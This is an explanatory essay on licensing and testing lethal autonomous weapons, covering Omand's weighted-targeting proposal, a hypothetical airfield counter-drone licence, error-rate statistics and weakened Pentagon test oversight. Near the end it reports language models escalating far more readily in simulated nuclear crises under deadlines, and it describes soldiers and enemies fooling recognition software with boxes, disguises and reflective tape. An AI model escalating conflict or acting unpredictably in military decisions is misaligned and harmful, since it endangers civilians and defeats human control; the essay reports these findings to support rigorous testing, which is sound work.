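Leaders hesitate to go to war partly because their own soldiers may die and voters will blame them. Weapons that fight without soldiers weaken that restraint, so governments may use force more often. Heyns and Enemark both conclude that total deaths could rise even if each attack did less harm. If autonomous weapons halved the number of civilians killed per attack but armies carried out three times as many attacks, civilian deaths would go up by half.

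One objection is that body armour and precise bombs also protect soldiers, and nobody wants to ban those. Heyns answers that reducing the risk to one side is different from removing it, because a war in which only one side can die is closer to one-sided killing. But remotely piloted drones had already removed most of that risk. The United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, a campaign that is hard to imagine with ground troops. The campaign fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since nobody knows what the United States would have done without drones, and neither Heyns nor Enemark offers a measurement.

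Making force easier to use also helps defenders. Ukraine is short of soldiers and fighting an invasion, and weapons that let it hold a front with fewer people may deter the next attack. It is therefore unclear whether autonomy would cause more wars overall.

Autonomous weapons need fewer people than remotely controlled ones, which matters most when a government uses them against its own citizens. A government that wants to shoot protesters needs thousands of soldiers or police officers to cooperate, and sometimes they refuse. In August 1991, members of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building for the leaders of a coup, and the coup collapsed. Heyns cites the observation that robots do not question their commanders. Human Rights Watch adds that the threat of such weapons alone could frighten people out of demonstrating.

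An army of robots would still need mechanics, programmers and officers, any of whom could refuse to help it fire on a crowd. But there would be far fewer of them than there are soldiers in a human army, and most would never have to look at the crowd. A licence offers little protection against a government that wants to misuse the weapon, because that government would also issue the licence. Courts and legislatures outside its control could help, where they exist.

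### David Omand's change of mind

In 2014 a commission chaired by David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions. In 2026 he announced that he had changed his mind. In his essay *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, he attributes the change to recent advances in AI and argues that the speed of modern war is forcing people out of individual decisions anyway.

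Omand does not claim that machines can be moral agents. He wants commanders to set numerical weights before a mission for the things an officer would consider, such as the military value of a target, confidence in its identification and expected civilian deaths. The weapon would then apply those weights in each case. According to Mail.ru's summary of an interview Omand gave to the Guardian, there would be six variables, and the settings would change from operation to operation.

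The essay gives no formula, but a simple one might work like this. A commander values a rocket launcher at 50 points and each expected civilian death at minus 10. The weapon calculates a 90% chance that the target is a launcher and an expected toll of three civilian deaths, so the score is 0.9 × 50 − 3 × 10 = 15, and it fires. If the commander had set each death at minus 20, the score would have been −15, and the weapon would not have fired.

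Officers already make such trade-offs, usually without writing them down. A number has the advantage that a court could examine it afterwards. Omand would hold the commander who set the weights accountable. But a military could also record human officers' reasons, so this benefit doesn't depend on letting the weapon fire by itself.

The weights also can't correct errors in the inputs. If the weapon detects three civilians when there are thirty in the cellar, the score will be wrong however carefully the commander chose the weights. Some rules in the law of war also can't be traded off. Proportionality involves weighing, but an attack must first meet the requirement of distinction, and no amount of military value makes it lawful to target a civilian. A safe version of Omand's system would need fixed prohibitions that the score could never override.

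Chris Cole, the director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, told the Guardian that Omand's position was as meaningless as it was dangerous. In Mail.ru's summary, Cole argues that AI only processes data and cannot tell civilians from combatants or judge proportionality. This is too sweeping, because software can tell a uniformed soldier in a tank from a child on a bicycle. But the difficult cases are the ones that matter, and Omand offers no test results for them, saying only that it should be possible to train AI to make these judgements.

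He also wants a supervisor to step in when something goes wrong, which is hard to reconcile with his argument from speed. If events move too fast for a person to approve a shot, a person usually won't have time to stop one either.

His remaining argument is that Russia and China are already fielding such weapons and that a treaty banning them is unrealistic. Many campaigners now ask for less than a total ban. In November Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots called for rules prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others. The remaining disagreement is largely over whether machines may target people. Omand thinks a machine could attack people in a way that reflects sound moral reasoning. He may be right, but so far this is a prediction. Mail.ru also notes that he has sat on the boards of defence companies and advises a firm that invests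 in cybersecurity.

### What the public thinks

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online Ipsos survey of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, conducted between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three were non-lethal, such as recommending evacuation routes. The other three were lethal, and the most extreme was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. Respondents also said how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

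| Country | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide on life and death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
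| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses everywhere, but only in Britain did its average fall below 4, the middle of the scale. Yet the last column shows that the same people agree strongly that machines should never make such decisions. The wording probably explains part of this discrepancy. The question described a *defence* system and *enemy units* but no civilians, and some respondents may have pictured something like a ship's gun. Jungherr and colleagues expect that principled opposition to lethal autonomy would have been more closely tied to people's answers if the question had described an attacking weapon.

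The averages may also overstate support for the weapons. About 12% of respondents rated none of the six uses, mostly because they felt unable to judge, and people with strong objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to be in that group.

Belief in the benefits of AI in general was the best predictor of support for its military use, ahead of hawkish views on foreign policy. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy lowered people's rating of the autonomous system but barely changed their average rating of the six uses. People who saw AI as riskier were slightly *more* supportive, perhaps because they feared falling behind an enemy.

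A government can learn from a survey like this what voters would tolerate. The survey may also have some legal relevance, since the Martens Clause, a long-standing principle of humanitarian law, refers to the "dictates of public conscience". But it can't establish whether a weapon would recognise a surrender, and the majority's moral view may be wrong. The sample also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, and hardly any of the respondents are likely to face one of these weapons.

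### The choices

An authority could refuse to license any weapon that selects its own targets. This is the only choice that fully satisfies the dignity argument, and it is the simplest to explain. But if the refusal covered missile defences, it would lead to the deaths of sailors whom a gun could have saved, even though the dignity argument is about killing people and hardly applies to shooting down a missile.

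A rule that let machines attack only objects would still permit those defences. It would have to define objects narrowly, because three civilians died in Zaporizhzhia in an attack by a Russian drone that had apparently been trained to find propane tanks, which are also objects. The ICRC's proposal to allow only targets that are military by nature would exclude propane tanks. It would not solve a problem Enemark raises, that Israel's Harpy drone apparently can't be relied on to break off its attack if someone walks up to the radar it is diving on. The arguments most clearly support letting machines attack incoming missiles and drones, which have nobody aboard. The case for letting them attack crewed tanks and ships is weaker, and depends on keeping civilians out of the area.

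Permission to use lethal force against people in bounded settings would go further. The best candidate might be a closed strip of land with very few civilians, such as the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, where South Korea has tried guard robots with an automatic mode. But in August 2024 a North Korean soldier crossed the border on foot to defect. A robot allowed to shoot people who crossed would have had to distinguish him from an attacker, and no published evidence suggests that it could do so reliably. Until such evidence exists, an authority has good reason to withhold this permission.

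Finally, a state could issue no special permission and rely on the general law of war, which already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. This would avoid arguments about what counts as autonomous, and the rules would not become outdated with each new model. But each state would judge its own weapons, usually in secret. Without a licence, the officer who launches a weapon would also have to decide how long it may search, over what area and for which targets.

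## Writing the terms of a limited licence

A licence would settle those questions before anyone launches the weapon. The ICRC points out that a commander can vouch for every possible strike only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

Boulanin and colleagues sort the limits into controls on the weapon, on its surroundings and on how people work with it. They expect almost any use to need all three, though tighter limits of one kind can make up for weaker limits of another. If the enemy can jam the radio link, for example, operators can't count on being able to supervise the weapon, so it needs a narrower range of targets and a shorter operating time.

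### Permitted targets

The strictest sensible limit on targets is the ICRC's, which allows only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and incoming missiles. This makes the rule of distinction easier to follow, because such objects rarely stop being lawful targets.

A looser licence could add objects that become military through their use or location, such as a hotel full of soldiers or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. These can be valuable targets, but the hotel becomes civilian again when the soldiers leave, so a system using a target list that is only a few hours out of date could kill tourists.

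The licence could also define targets by behaviour, such as any car that approaches a checkpoint at more than 60 km/h. That would cover a car bomb that no list of military vehicles includes, but also a father rushing an injured child to hospital. Behaviour works better as an extra condition, for example by requiring that the object be a known type of attack drone and be flying towards the base.

The ICRC wants to exclude people as targets partly because a swarm that cannot recognise surrender could kill everyone who tried to give up, which might break the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

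The licence also has to state what the sensors must detect. A soldier knows what "tanks" means, but a weapon that detects large, hot, slow objects may attack a combine harvester. If the description is too narrow, the enemy can prevent a tank from matching it by covering the tank with a tarpaulin.

### Place, duration and number of strikes

Limiting where the weapon can operate lets the commander find out what is there before activating it, as the rule of precautions requires. The licence might fix the weapon to one spot, or let it move within a mapped area that excludes schools and hospitals. If the area is too large or the map is out of date, the weapon may hit things that nobody checked beforehand.

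Duration matters because people move. A bus travelling at 40 km/h covers about 7 km in ten minutes and 40 km in an hour. The area a commander would have to check to be sure that no bus reaches the target grows with the square of the time, so an hour's operation would require checking 36 times as much land as a ten-minute one. But if the time is too short, the operation will often end before the weapon finds a target.

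A cap on the number of strikes limits the damage from a mistake that the software would otherwise repeat. It also supports proportionality, because the tenth strike may achieve much less than the first. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions set a precedent by exempting weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if, among other conditions, each one seeks a single target object and can destroy or deactivate itself.

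An enemy can use up a low cap with cheap decoys, so it may be better for the weapon to pause at the cap until a person allows it to continue. *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from a UN expert group, also lists the number of strikes among the limits states should set.

### Weapon effect and civilians

A weapon system can select the right target and still kill people nearby. Limits on the weapon's effects help meet the requirements of proportionality and precautions. For instance, the US Army's land-based version of the Phalanx gun fires rounds that self-destruct in the air if they miss, because ordinary rounds would fall on the surrounding area. A less destructive weapon, such as a net, may not stop a fast drone.

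The ICRC wants autonomous weapons used only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. This limit would make the commander's legal judgement much easier, but it would rule out using the weapons in most towns, including those an army is trying to defend.

A less strict licence could let the army clear the area first, with barriers and warnings on land or an exclusion zone at sea. The army might then wrongly treat the warning as proof that everyone has left. Some people can't leave, and others will not have heard the warning. They are still civilians, and the army still has to avoid harming them.

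### Why proportionality does not fit into a number

A licence could also try to set a fixed rule for proportionality, such as forbidding any strike likely to kill more than two civilians. But two deaths would be excessive for an empty army lorry and might not be for a rocket launcher about to fire on a crowded barracks. The value of a single target also changes over time. Destroying a radar may matter a great deal an hour before an air raid and hardly at all the day after.

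States have also long disagreed about how much of a larger attack to count when judging the value of a single strike. The ICRC gives the example of weapons that search for enemy radars as part of an attack on air defences, where the value of hitting each radar depends partly on the rest of the attack. The commander must weigh that value against the expected civilian harm, including foreseeable indirect harm such as deaths in a hospital that loses power.

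Boulanin and colleagues report that some experts believe better technology could eventually overcome these difficulties, while others hold that the law requires human judgement however good the technology becomes. In practice, both groups accept the need for limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision.

The person who decides on the attack must make the judgement. The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, so the commander has to judge then and consider the worst strike the weapon could carry out. On a rival view, the attack begins only when the weapon detects a target. No person has to be involved at that moment, so it is hard to see who would make the judgement.

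The duty continues after activation. If a school bus appears, whoever is supervising must call off the strike if they can.

An official who writes a licence months before a strike doesn't know how valuable the target will be or who will be near it. A number in the licence can therefore serve only as a ceiling. The licence can forbid a strike above that number even if the commander would have allowed it, but a strike within the number is still unlawful if it is disproportionate.

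### Supervision and lost links

Supervision helps to satisfy the rule of precautions. A licence can require prior approval for some targets and supervised operation for others, or vary these requirements during a mission. Turkey told UN talks in September 2026 that human control need not mean constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. That is reasonable while a drone is flying to the front, but much less so once it is armed and searching for targets.

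The typical mistake is to require a supervisor but not give them enough time to stop a shot. A licence should state how many seconds the supervisor has, allowing for any delay in the link to the weapon. That delay can range from milliseconds to minutes.

It should also state how many people are needed. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from two robotics researchers, Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

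people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

Under this rule, one robot with one weapon needs three people. A swarm of 20 drones with one weapon each would need 41, which defeats much of the purpose of a swarm. The rule is well over a decade old and may be too strict for current machines, but an army that wants one person to supervise 20 drones should have to show that this works.

If a weapon loses its link to its operator, it can carry on, return, destroy itself or hold fire. The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that can't keep to its limits of time and area to break off the engagement or request input from its operator. A similar rule dates from 1907, when a treaty banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control.

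Blycha and colleagues propose building such limits into hardware so that, without a connection, a machine's authority lapses at a pre-set point. If a gun loses its link, holding fire is safest for bystanders, but this lets the enemy disarm the gun by jamming the link. Running a cable to the gun largely solves this problem. A drone deep in enemy territory can't use a cable, so it needs a strict time limit.

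### Software version and expiry

A licence has to name the software version, because an update can change what the weapon attacks. In the ICRC's view, a weapon whose software keeps learning during an attack would probably be indiscriminate by nature, since its user can't foresee what it will do. A US senior review lapses when the software, its use or the enemy's expected countermeasures change "substantially", so whether a review still holds depends largely on who interprets that word.

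Freezing the software completely would be a mistake too, because the enemy will change its drones and testers will find faults that need fixing quickly. One compromise would be to let engineers add a place or object to the no-strike list at once, but require a new permission for any change that lets the weapon attack in more cases. This works for simple rules, but with a retrained neural network, nobody can be sure that an update has only made the weapon more cautious.

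An expiry date forces someone to review the evidence again. Six months after approval, there may be new houses near the gun or new decoys in the air. Nobody notices such changes if the term is too long, but if it is too short, officials sign renewals without reading the file.

A written expiry date can't stop a gun from firing, so the weapon also needs a clock that enforces the date. But switching off a defensive gun in the middle of an attack could kill the people it protects. It would be safer if, once the licence expired, the gun again needed a person's approval before firing.

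### A licence for an airfield

Suppose a country at war wants to protect an airfield from attack drones that fly at 50 metres a second (180 km/h). Its gun stands beside the control tower, and its radar can detect a drone 8 km away. A housing estate begins 1.6 km from the gun. The licence below is hypothetical, and its values are illustrative.

| Term | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Holder | The airfield commander, who must decide on each activation |
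| System | One 30 mm gun with radar and thermal cameras |
| May fire at, under supervision | Uncrewed aircraft less than 4 m long and 4 m wide that are flying towards the airfield and match a listed type of attack drone on both radar and camera |
| Needs prior approval from the duty officer | Anything that may carry people, including any aircraft that is larger or that the sensors can't measure; any drone less than 30 m above the ground |
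| May never fire at | People, vehicles or anything else on the ground |
| Place | Within 2 km of the gun, except over the housing estate and a 400 m strip around it |
| Duration | Two hours per activation |
| Number of engagements | 12, then a pause until a supervisor allows 12 more |
| Weapon effect | Rounds that explode just beyond the target if they miss; no shot if rounds or wreckage could land on the estate |
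| Civilians | The commander first closes the airspace and the public road along the fence |
| Supervision | Three people, watching the targets, the surroundings and the system itself; each target appears on their screens for at least 10 seconds before the gun fires, and any of them can stop it |
| Lost link | The gun is connected by cable; it stops firing if the supervisors lose contact for 2 seconds |
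| Software | Version 4.2 only, with no learning in service |
| Expiry | Six months, after which every shot needs prior approval |

Radar would normally detect a drone long before it reached the firing zone, so waiting ten seconds would usually do little harm. The delay could matter in an attack like Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine launched drones from lorries parked near the airfields, so the draft should also let a supervisor order a shot sooner.

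An American gun like this would probably fall under Directive 3000.09's exemption from senior review, so its terms would depend on more junior officials.

### An air ambulance with a failed transponder

A helicopter flying at 60 metres a second is carrying a patient to a hospital on the far side of the airfield. Its transponder, the device that identifies it by radio, has failed, and the pilot doesn't know that the airspace is closed.

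Under this draft, the gun can't fire at the helicopter without approval, because the helicopter is longer than 4 m. A licence that treated every aircraft without a transponder signal as a drone would let the gun shoot it down. The duty officer has 100 seconds before the helicopter comes within 2 km, which is enough time to call the pilot on the emergency frequency, ring the hospital and look at the camera picture. In fog, the cameras may show only a warm blur, but the gun still can't fire without approval, because the draft requires it for anything the sensors can't measure.

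Ukraine has turned light aeroplanes into long-range attack drones, and this caution would also prevent the gun from firing at one of those by itself. The resulting delay seems acceptable, since an aircraft of that size is usually visible early. The wording "may carry people" is better than "crewed", because a few passenger drones carry people without a pilot.

An officer can still approve a shot by mistake. In July 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. They believed it was a fighter descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis system had recorded it climbing. Boulanin and colleagues treat this as a case of people trusting a machine too little. The draft should also list what the duty officer must check before approving a shot, starting with the aircraft's recorded height and course.

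### A drone over the housing estate

If an attack drone crossed the estate at a height of 300 m, a licence with only a 2 km circle would let the gun fire while the drone was above the houses. The draft forbids this. It also includes a strip around the estate because, without air resistance, wreckage from that height would take about 8 seconds to fall and travel nearly 400 m horizontally in that time.

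If a drone is heading for the airfield, its wreckage would mostly fall away from the houses, but the gun would be firing towards them. Rounds that explode just beyond the target reduce this danger. Once the drone has left the strip, it is 1.2 km from the gun and 24 seconds from the tower. The gun can still stop it, but has less time to try again if it misses.

The enemy may notice and send every drone over the estate. The commander would then want permission to fire over the houses, but it would be better to add a second weapon, such as an interceptor that can catch small drones in a net and tow them away. The commander could also move the gun so that it fires along the edge of the estate instead of towards it.

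A more serious gap in the draft is that it does not let the gun fire if the drone turns and dives at an apartment block, even though shooting it down might save more people than the wreckage would kill. But the falling warhead could also explode among the houses. Whether to fire depends on where the drone is heading, what it carries and who is below, and the answer could change within seconds. The licence should let the duty officer approve such a shot as an exception, but should not let the software fire without that approval.

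### A surrendering soldier near the fence

The licence never allows the gun to fire at people, so its software doesn't need to work out whether an enemy soldier who walks up to the fence with his hands raised is surrendering. Guards can shout instructions and wait.

After a few raids by saboteurs, the commander might ask for a licence that also covers armed people near the fence. The software would then have to recognise surrender, which has no single agreed sign. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a wish to negotiate. A frightened soldier trying to surrender may have no flag and may still be holding a rifle. The commander should post more guards instead of asking for a wider licence.

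Even the narrow licence could get him killed. Suppose his own side has sent a drone after him, and it is hovering 20 m above his head. The drone is a permitted type of target, but rounds fired at it would explode just above him. The 30 m rule requires the duty officer to approve the shot. That rule also slows the defence against drones that fly low to avoid radar, so the commander will be tempted to drop the rule.

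A formula for proportionality might not protect the soldier either. The rule's wording mentions only harm to civilians, and lawyers disagree about whether it also covers soldiers who are out of the fight. Software that followed the wording would give his life no weight. The duty officer can see that the soldier is giving up, and can hold fire while he runs for cover, unless the drone is about to attack.

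## How much testing a lethal system needs

Before signing the airfield licence, an official would want to know how often the gun will pick the wrong target. Testers can check its cable and clock in an afternoon, but it can take thousands of trials to estimate even roughly how often the drone-recognition software will make a mistake. The enemy may make that estimate obsolete a week later.

### What a test has to show

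The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires evidence that an autonomous weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also fail rarely and do little damage when it fails. The directive counts enemy jamming and decoys as causes of failure, along with coding errors and unforeseen situations, so a developer can't excuse a wrongful shot by blaming the enemy.

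The directive calls for unintended engagements to be reduced to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, but doesn't specify how rare failures must be. Under the directive, reducing them does not mean avoiding risk by never firing. A senior research official is responsible for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but no such thresholds appear to be public.

Testing whether the airfield gun fails safely is fairly easy. Engineers can unplug the cable and check that firing stops within two seconds, or set the clock past the expiry date and check that the gun requests approval. They can test its fixed rules just below and just above each limit, such as with drones at 29 m and 31 m. If the gun requests approval at 29 m, it should also do so at 15 m, so a few dozen flights can cover a rule like that.

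There is no such shortcut for testing recognition software. It may identify a drone correctly against a blue or grey sky but fail when the sun is behind the drone, and nobody can list all such cases in advance.

### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose testers disconnect a gun's trigger and fly 300 friendly drones through the firing zone, one at a time, and the software never selects one. A gun that wrongly selects one friendly drone in 200 would still have a 22% chance of passing this test.

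If the true error rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the trials are independent. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

upper bound on the error rate = 3/n

If a system completes 300 trials without a wrongful engagement, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 such trials, which would take more than four years at 20 flights a day. If there is one wrongful engagement in n trials, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, so testers would need about 47,000 trials in total.

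### Ten drones and ten false alarms

An error rate also means little unless we know what share of the objects the gun tracks will be harmless. Suppose it tracks 1,000 objects, of which 10 are attack drones and the rest are harmless, such as birds and friendly drones. The software classifies 99% of each group correctly. On average, it flags 9.9 of the 10 attack drones, but it also flags 1% of the 990 harmless objects, or 9.9 of them. Half of its alarms are therefore false, even though the manufacturer could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy.

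| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hostile, 990 harmless, 99% accuracy | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 1 hostile, 999 harmless, 99% accuracy | 1.0 | 10.0 | 91% |
| 10 hostile, 90 harmless, 99% accuracy | 9.9 | 0.9 | 8% |
| 10 hostile, 990 harmless, 99.99% accuracy on harmless objects | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |

The third row shows why the licence requires the commander to close the airspace. Closing it removes most of the harmless traffic, though not birds, and cuts false alarms by a factor of eleven without changing the software.

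The last row shows that better software could achieve even more, but it assumes an error rate of 1 in 10,000, which takes those 30,000 clean trials to demonstrate. Even at that rate, if 1,000 harmless objects pass each week, the gun will select a wrong target about once every ten weeks. The supervisors would have to catch two or three such mistakes over a six-month licence.

The licence also requires a match on both radar and camera, but the two sensors' errors are usually related. For example, both armies in Ukraine fly the same Chinese-made quadcopters, so a friendly one looks hostile on both radar and camera. If each sensor wrongly matched 1% of harmless objects and their errors were unrelated, both would wrongly match only 1 harmless object in 10,000. Related errors make that rate higher.

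### Why 300 trials may count as 44

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent, and test flights rarely are. Suppose testers make 30 flights on each of ten days. Flights on the same day share the weather, the light and perhaps the drone, so their results are correlated, say at 0.2. The standard correction divides 300 by 1 + 29 × 0.2, which leaves the equivalent of about 44 independent trials and raises the upper bound from 1% to about 7%. Spreading the same 300 flights over 100 days would lower it to about 1.4%.

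A similar problem affects tests on stored images. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes how developers commonly split one dataset at random, training the model on one part and testing it on the other. If the data come from video, neighbouring frames can end up in both parts, so the model is tested on pictures almost identical to those it learned from. A test is much more informative when developers hold back whole places, seasons and types of drone from the training data.

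A computer can simulate 30,000 raids overnight, far more than testers could fly, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as an air ambulance in fog during an attack. Simulation is a good way to find faults, but it is weaker proof of a low error rate, because 30,000 runs without an error bound the rate only in the simulated world, where the fog may be simpler than real fog. Testers should repeat a sample of the simulated cases with real aircraft to check whether the results agree.

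The army could also install the gun at the airfield with its trigger disconnected and record what it would have shot at. Two hundred harmless objects a day would add up to 30,000 in five months. Many would be repeat sightings of the same gulls, so they would count for fewer than 30,000 independent trials, but the test would at least include the birds the gun would encounter in service.

### Snow, cardboard boxes and decoys

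A test result applies to the conditions of the test. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while the Maven targeting software was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Anyone who had tested the software only in summer would have greatly overestimated its accuracy in snow. The software has probably improved a lot since then.

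Unlike snow, an enemy will try to fool the system. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which eight US marines had to reach a robot undetected. Engineers had trained the robot to detect people, but it had learned what marines look like when they walk normally, and all eight reached it. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree.

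For this reason, a weapon has no fixed error rate in war. A gun might err once in 10,000 ordinary cases, then miss nearly every drone carrying a strip of reflective tape after the enemy discovers that the tape makes a drone look like a bird. More ordinary trials would not have revealed this. The army needs a separate team that tries to fool the gun using the budget and materials the enemy is likely to have, and the official should ask how long the team took to succeed. If it took an afternoon, a large number of error-free trials is little reason to trust the gun.

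### Retesting after an update

When engineers fix the reflective-tape problem, they create a new version of the software, so strictly speaking the earlier trials tested a different weapon. Directive 3000.09 requires tests after any change to confirm that critical safety features still work. It also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. These requirements conflict if a full test takes years and the enemy changes its drones every month.

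After an update, engineers can run the recorded sensor data from every earlier trial through the new version within hours and examine each case where its choice differs from the old version's. New flights can then concentrate on whatever the update was meant to change. But if engineers reuse the same recordings for every update, they will gradually fit the software to those recordings. An independent tester should therefore keep some recordings secret and add new ones regularly.

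Some systems change without an update. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, consider AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, use other software and may remember earlier work. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch officer to the next, with its own earlier guesses mixed in with the observations. What the agent remembers now affects what it does, but its version number stays the same, so nothing triggers a retest. The airfield gun avoids this problem because its licence forbids learning in service.

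### Language models in military tasks

The Pentagon is already preparing to use agents of this kind in targeting. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, which is meant to search intelligence continuously and present commanders with options. It promised to test the system rigorously, but it isn't clear that anyone knows how to do that.

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices, such as that repeated trials are independent, and argue that agents weaken all eight. For example, an agent might propose moving a repair unit between two rear areas, or moving the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack starts. Both are "reassignments", so a tester might check one and assume the other is fine. An agent's steps also depend on each other, so an early mistake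 can change everything after it.

The review ran no experiments, and secret programmes may have better methods. But experiments with language models in simulated crises support the same conclusion. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three-quarters of those with a deadline, in which it was far more willing to escalate. With so few games the percentages are rough, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a tester who had run only the open-ended games would have approved the model without seeing how much more willing it was to escalate under a deadline.

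In 2024 Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five older models for advice in a simulated military crisis. For most of them, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the models' built-in randomness did. A test of such a model should therefore vary the wording as well as the situation, and repeat each case many times.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims about how such a system will behave. They think narrower claims are possible once methods mature, for example that an agent stays within a defined mission, that separate checks block forbidden actions, or that its answers vary by a known amount. Those assurances are useful for an agent that sorts reports, but they aren't enough to justify letting one fire a weapon.

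### How safe is safe enough

Suppose the tests are as good as anyone can make them. The official still has to decide what result to accept.

Requiring the gun to make fewer errors than a human means measuring the human error rate too. If duty officers facing the same simulated raids wrongly approve 1 harmless object in 1,000, the gun needs about 3,000 trials with harmless objects, and no wrongful approvals, to show that it errs less often. Average error rates also hide the risk that every gun with the same software will make the same mistake on the same night, whereas officers' mistakes vary.

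A comparison with the alternative weapon is more practical, because it covers the commander's actual choices. The alternative might be the same gun with prior approval. Suppose that in 100 simulated raids the supervised gun shoots down two friendly drones and lets three attack drones through. With prior approval, it shoots down no friendly drones but lets nine attack drones through. The right choice depends on what the six extra attack drones would hit. But Enemark's objection to using soldiers as the benchmark applies here too, since a bad enough alternative makes almost anything look acceptable.

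A fixed threshold avoids that. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, licenses a rocket launch only if the expected number of casualties among the public is at most 1 in 10,000. Engineers don't measure this risk through repeated launches. They calculate it from the failure rates of parts, the likely path of debris and maps of where people live. The army could calculate the risk from the gun's falling shells in the same way, but this method doesn't work for a neural network, because it has no parts with known failure rates.

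Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose a way to set risk thresholds for these weapons. They rate each possible harm as a negligible, low, high or extreme risk, based on its severity, from minimal to major, and its likelihood, in five bands. They then adjust for the strength of the evidence, so that a low probability based on weak evidence can count the same as a higher one based on strong evidence. A forum of states, armed forces, civilians and humanitarian groups would weigh the risk against the weapon's benefits and decide how much risk to tolerate.

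The best part is the adjustment for weak evidence, which would stop a manufacturer from getting the same credit for 300 clean trials as for 30,000. Considering severity separately is also sensible, because an error that kills a helicopter's crew is much worse than one that wastes ammunition on a gull.

But the likelihood bands are far too coarse. The lowest runs from 0 to 20%, and a *major* harm in that band is rated only a low risk. The airfield gun would get the same rating whether it wrongly fired once in 10,000 times or once in six. Blanchard and colleagues present the matrix as a starting point, and continuous scales, one refinement they suggest, would help.

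They also raise several objections. Two regulators may rate the same weapon differently because the scores are partly subjective. There is no agreement on how much risk is acceptable, and they decline to put numbers on the legal principles for fear of seeming arbitrary. It is unclear who belongs to the community that decides. This last objection is probably the most serious, because the families on the housing estate bear much of the risk and a forum of governments and experts could easily leave them out.

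An official could reasonably set a maximum rate for errors that could kill many people, such as firing at an aircraft carrying passengers, and allow no exceptions for military benefit. For lesser errors, the gun would have to do better than the best available alternative.

### The Pentagon's test office

Whatever the standard, someone other than the manufacturer and the customer who wants the system should check the test results. In the United States, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, does this. Congress created the office in 1983 after several weapons scandals, and Directive 3000.09 requires it to judge whether tests of the autonomous weapons it oversees are realistic enough.

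In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained that the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), he ordered a 76% cut, from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, adds up to only 89 posts before the cut, which would make the cut 66%. By January 2026 the office had grown back to 45 posts.

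The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. As of February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route to the field. The armed services must still test autonomous weapons that the office doesn't oversee, but the service that wants the weapon judges its own tests. Staff also told the auditors that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming and deception that an autonomous weapon most needs to withstand. The auditors found a greater risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case of one reaching troops.

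The office's budget may be cut next. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a budget table, lists $336.1 million for the office in fiscal year 2026 and a request of $112.4 million for 2027, a cut of two-thirds. A June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would provide slightly more, $127.4 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working on its draft in mid-November, and no final figure seems to be settled.

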